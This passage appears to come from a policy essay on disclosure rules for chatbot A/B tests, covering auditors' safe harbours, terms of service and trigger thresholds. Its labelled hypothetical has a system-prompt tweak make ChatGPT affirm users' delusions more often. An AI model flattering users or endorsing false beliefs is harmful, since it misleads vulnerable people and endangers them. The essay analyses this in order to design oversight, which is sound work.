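New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now largely follows the Californian law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident instead of 15 days. Neither law would normally apply when a company gives a small share of users a more flattering chatbot.

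The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can go further because it can compel a company to produce its records. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how the companies test for harm before and after deployment, and how they make money from engagement. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A/B test results could easily fall within such demands, but the answers go to the agency, and outside researchers may never see them.

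The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the arrangement works like licensing in practice, partly because the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The government can therefore act against a product after launch. But nothing published about the framework requires a company to report a new system prompt or an A/B test, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release details.

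### Terms of service and safe harbours

An auditor with no legal right to data can still test the product, unless the terms of service forbid it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they studied restrict benchmarking or competing uses. Cohere's terms prohibit using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which the researchers think could plausibly cover benchmarking.

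Only Cohere's clause clearly applies to an ordinary auditor, so "six of nine" is a pessimistic reading. A university that publishes ChatGPT's refusal rates isn't building a rival product. The paper's one example of enforcement also involves a competitor. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Still, a cautious university lawyer might advise against a study because of an ambiguous clause, and nobody outside the university would hear about it.

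Providers that disclose more about their models aren't always more open to testing. Cohere had the second-highest disclosure score but has these restrictions, while the three providers without them (Meta, DeepSeek and AI21) all scored below average.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a regulatory safe harbour, which would protect people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, they might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. The notice should come after the auditor has collected the model's answers, or the provider would know which accounts to treat specially. A strict ban on commercial aims would also exclude newspapers and paid auditors, who do much of this work. The rule need only exclude companies that want to copy the model or compete with it.

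Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked companies to make two voluntary commitments. The legal commitment is not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow the company's rules for reporting faults, and the technical one is not to suspend researchers' accounts for that research. The technical commitment probably matters more for an audit of a chat app. A lawsuit is unlikely, but an auditor who opens 300 accounts and uses each to ask the same questions about self-harm looks much like an abuser, and a suspension halfway through could ruin the study.

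Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, so that companies don't choose only friendly researchers. But vouching makes the accounts identifiable again. For audits of live variants, it might be better if the university kept the list of accounts and revealed one only if the provider suspended it. The provider would then have to restore the account quickly, and the auditor would stop using it for her main results.

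The Code of Practice already contains a limited safe harbour. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing their models and publishing the findings, provided the evaluators avoid harms such as disrupting the service or misusing personal data. Extending that promise to everyone who audits the app in good faith would place little extra burden on the companies.

Business customers can negotiate their own terms. Chishti and colleagues suggest that a company using a model should write down what it needs, such as valid formatting in every reply and no security faults in generated code, and block any update that fails its tests. This works if the company can keep using the old version. When a provider changes a chat app directly, the customer's tests can detect a problem only after staff have started to encounter it. A large customer could therefore ask for advance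 notice of changes and to be excluded from live tests that affect its work.

### Which changes should trigger disclosure

To replace vague terms such as "material change", Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model fully again |
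| Drift | Behaviour on a large set of prompts moves beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, reasoning budget or tokeniser (which splits text into pieces) | Log the change within a fixed period |

The paper gives its numerical thresholds only as illustrations and leaves regulators to set the real ones. The component trigger is the most useful of the three for live tests because it doesn't require anyone to show that behaviour changed. But its list of components covers only the software around the model. New weights would require disclosure only if they set off one of the other two triggers, so a provider could retrain the model slightly and disclose nothing. Adding weights to the list would close this gap.

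Suppose OpenAI adds a line to ChatGPT's system prompt that tells the model to be more supportive of users' plans, and serves it to 2% of users for two weeks. That is about 18 million people a week. (The change and the results below are invented.)

The component trigger applies at once because the system prompt has changed, and the trigger has no exception for small groups. With a seven-day reporting period, OpenAI must log the change while the test is still running. With a 30-day period, the test could end before anyone outside OpenAI hears of it, so the period should be shorter than a typical test.

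To check for drift, OpenAI sends a fixed set of 1,000 questions to the old and new versions. In an earlier test, two runs of the old version gave different kinds of answers, such as a refusal instead of full advice, to 3% of the questions, and OpenAI has set the threshold at 6%. The new version differs from the old one on 9% of them, so the drift trigger applies and OpenAI must update its documentation.

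OpenAI could get a different result by comparing answers from all its users before and after the change. Only 2% of them have the new prompt, so the average difference would be 0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 9% = 3.12%, far below the threshold. A provider that measured drift this way could test almost anything on a small group without setting off the trigger. The rule should therefore require providers to measure each variant separately.

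The capability trigger gives the least satisfactory result. Refusals on the safety test fall only from 12% to 11.5%. But in 1,140 conversations with people who show signs of delusion, the new version supports the false belief 4% of the time, compared with 2% for the old one. The paper's wording covers refusals, benchmark scores and dangerous capabilities. Agreeing with a delusion is none of these, so OpenAI would only have to write a log entry and a paragraph of documentation for a change that doubled the rate of a serious harm. The safety test should cover harmful agreement as well as refusals, and a significant rise in either should require a full evaluation.

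Even then, the scheme would require disclosure but would not stop the test. OpenAI could run all these checks before any user got the new prompt. They take about 4,300 test conversations, far fewer than the live test would produce in its first hour.

### Objections to the triggers

Providers make many small changes, and a duty to report them all could make the important ones hard to find. A provider that makes 300 changes a year to parts of the product that affect replies would log about six entries a week. Its release software already records when each change starts and stops, so it could publish most of each entry automatically. Auditors could then search by date and component, and read closely only the entries that also set off another trigger.

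Testing all those changes for drift is harder. If the threshold is set so that an unchanged product exceeds it 5% of the time, 300 tests would produce about 15 false alarms a year. Lowering that rate to 1% would reduce the false alarms to about three but miss more real changes. Chishti and colleagues had the same difficulty choosing thresholds for business customers and regard it as unsolved. Repeating the flagged tests with new prompts would remove most false alarms at little extra cost.

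A provider cannot test every combination of changes, but it could test each change alone and then the pairs most likely to interact, such as a warmer tone and a looser safety classifier.

Providers could also game the thresholds. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a company might tune its product to the official prompts while its behaviour changed elsewhere. They suggest replacing the prompts regularly or giving trusted outsiders secret ones, and accept that neither would fully solve the problem. A provider could also split a large change into several small ones. With a threshold of 6 percentage points, five updates of 2 points each would pass, even if they all pushed in the same direction. Comparing each new version with the last fully evaluated one, instead of with its predecessor, would catch the third or fourth update.

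A harder objection is that disclosure can spoil a test, because people who know about a change may react differently to it. Visible variant codes make this worse, because users will compare them online and soon work out what each means.

Delayed disclosure is reasonable for most tests. The provider could file the details with a regulator before the test starts and tell the public only that a system-prompt test is under way. It would publish the rest within two weeks of the test ending, whether or not it launched the change. Auditors could still narrow down the date and component while the test was live. The provider should lose the right to this delay if it sees signs of serious harm, since the people affected then need the information more than the provider needs a clean result. Tests serious enough to require consent could not be secret in any case.

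Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist because the triggers would raise their costs, expose them to more audits and limit the freedom that silent updates give them. They note that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices must already report certain changes and retest their products. Those industries change their products much less often than chat providers do, so the same procedures would be too slow for chat models. Providers should still be able to publish the date of each change, even if it reaches 18 million people in an afternoon.
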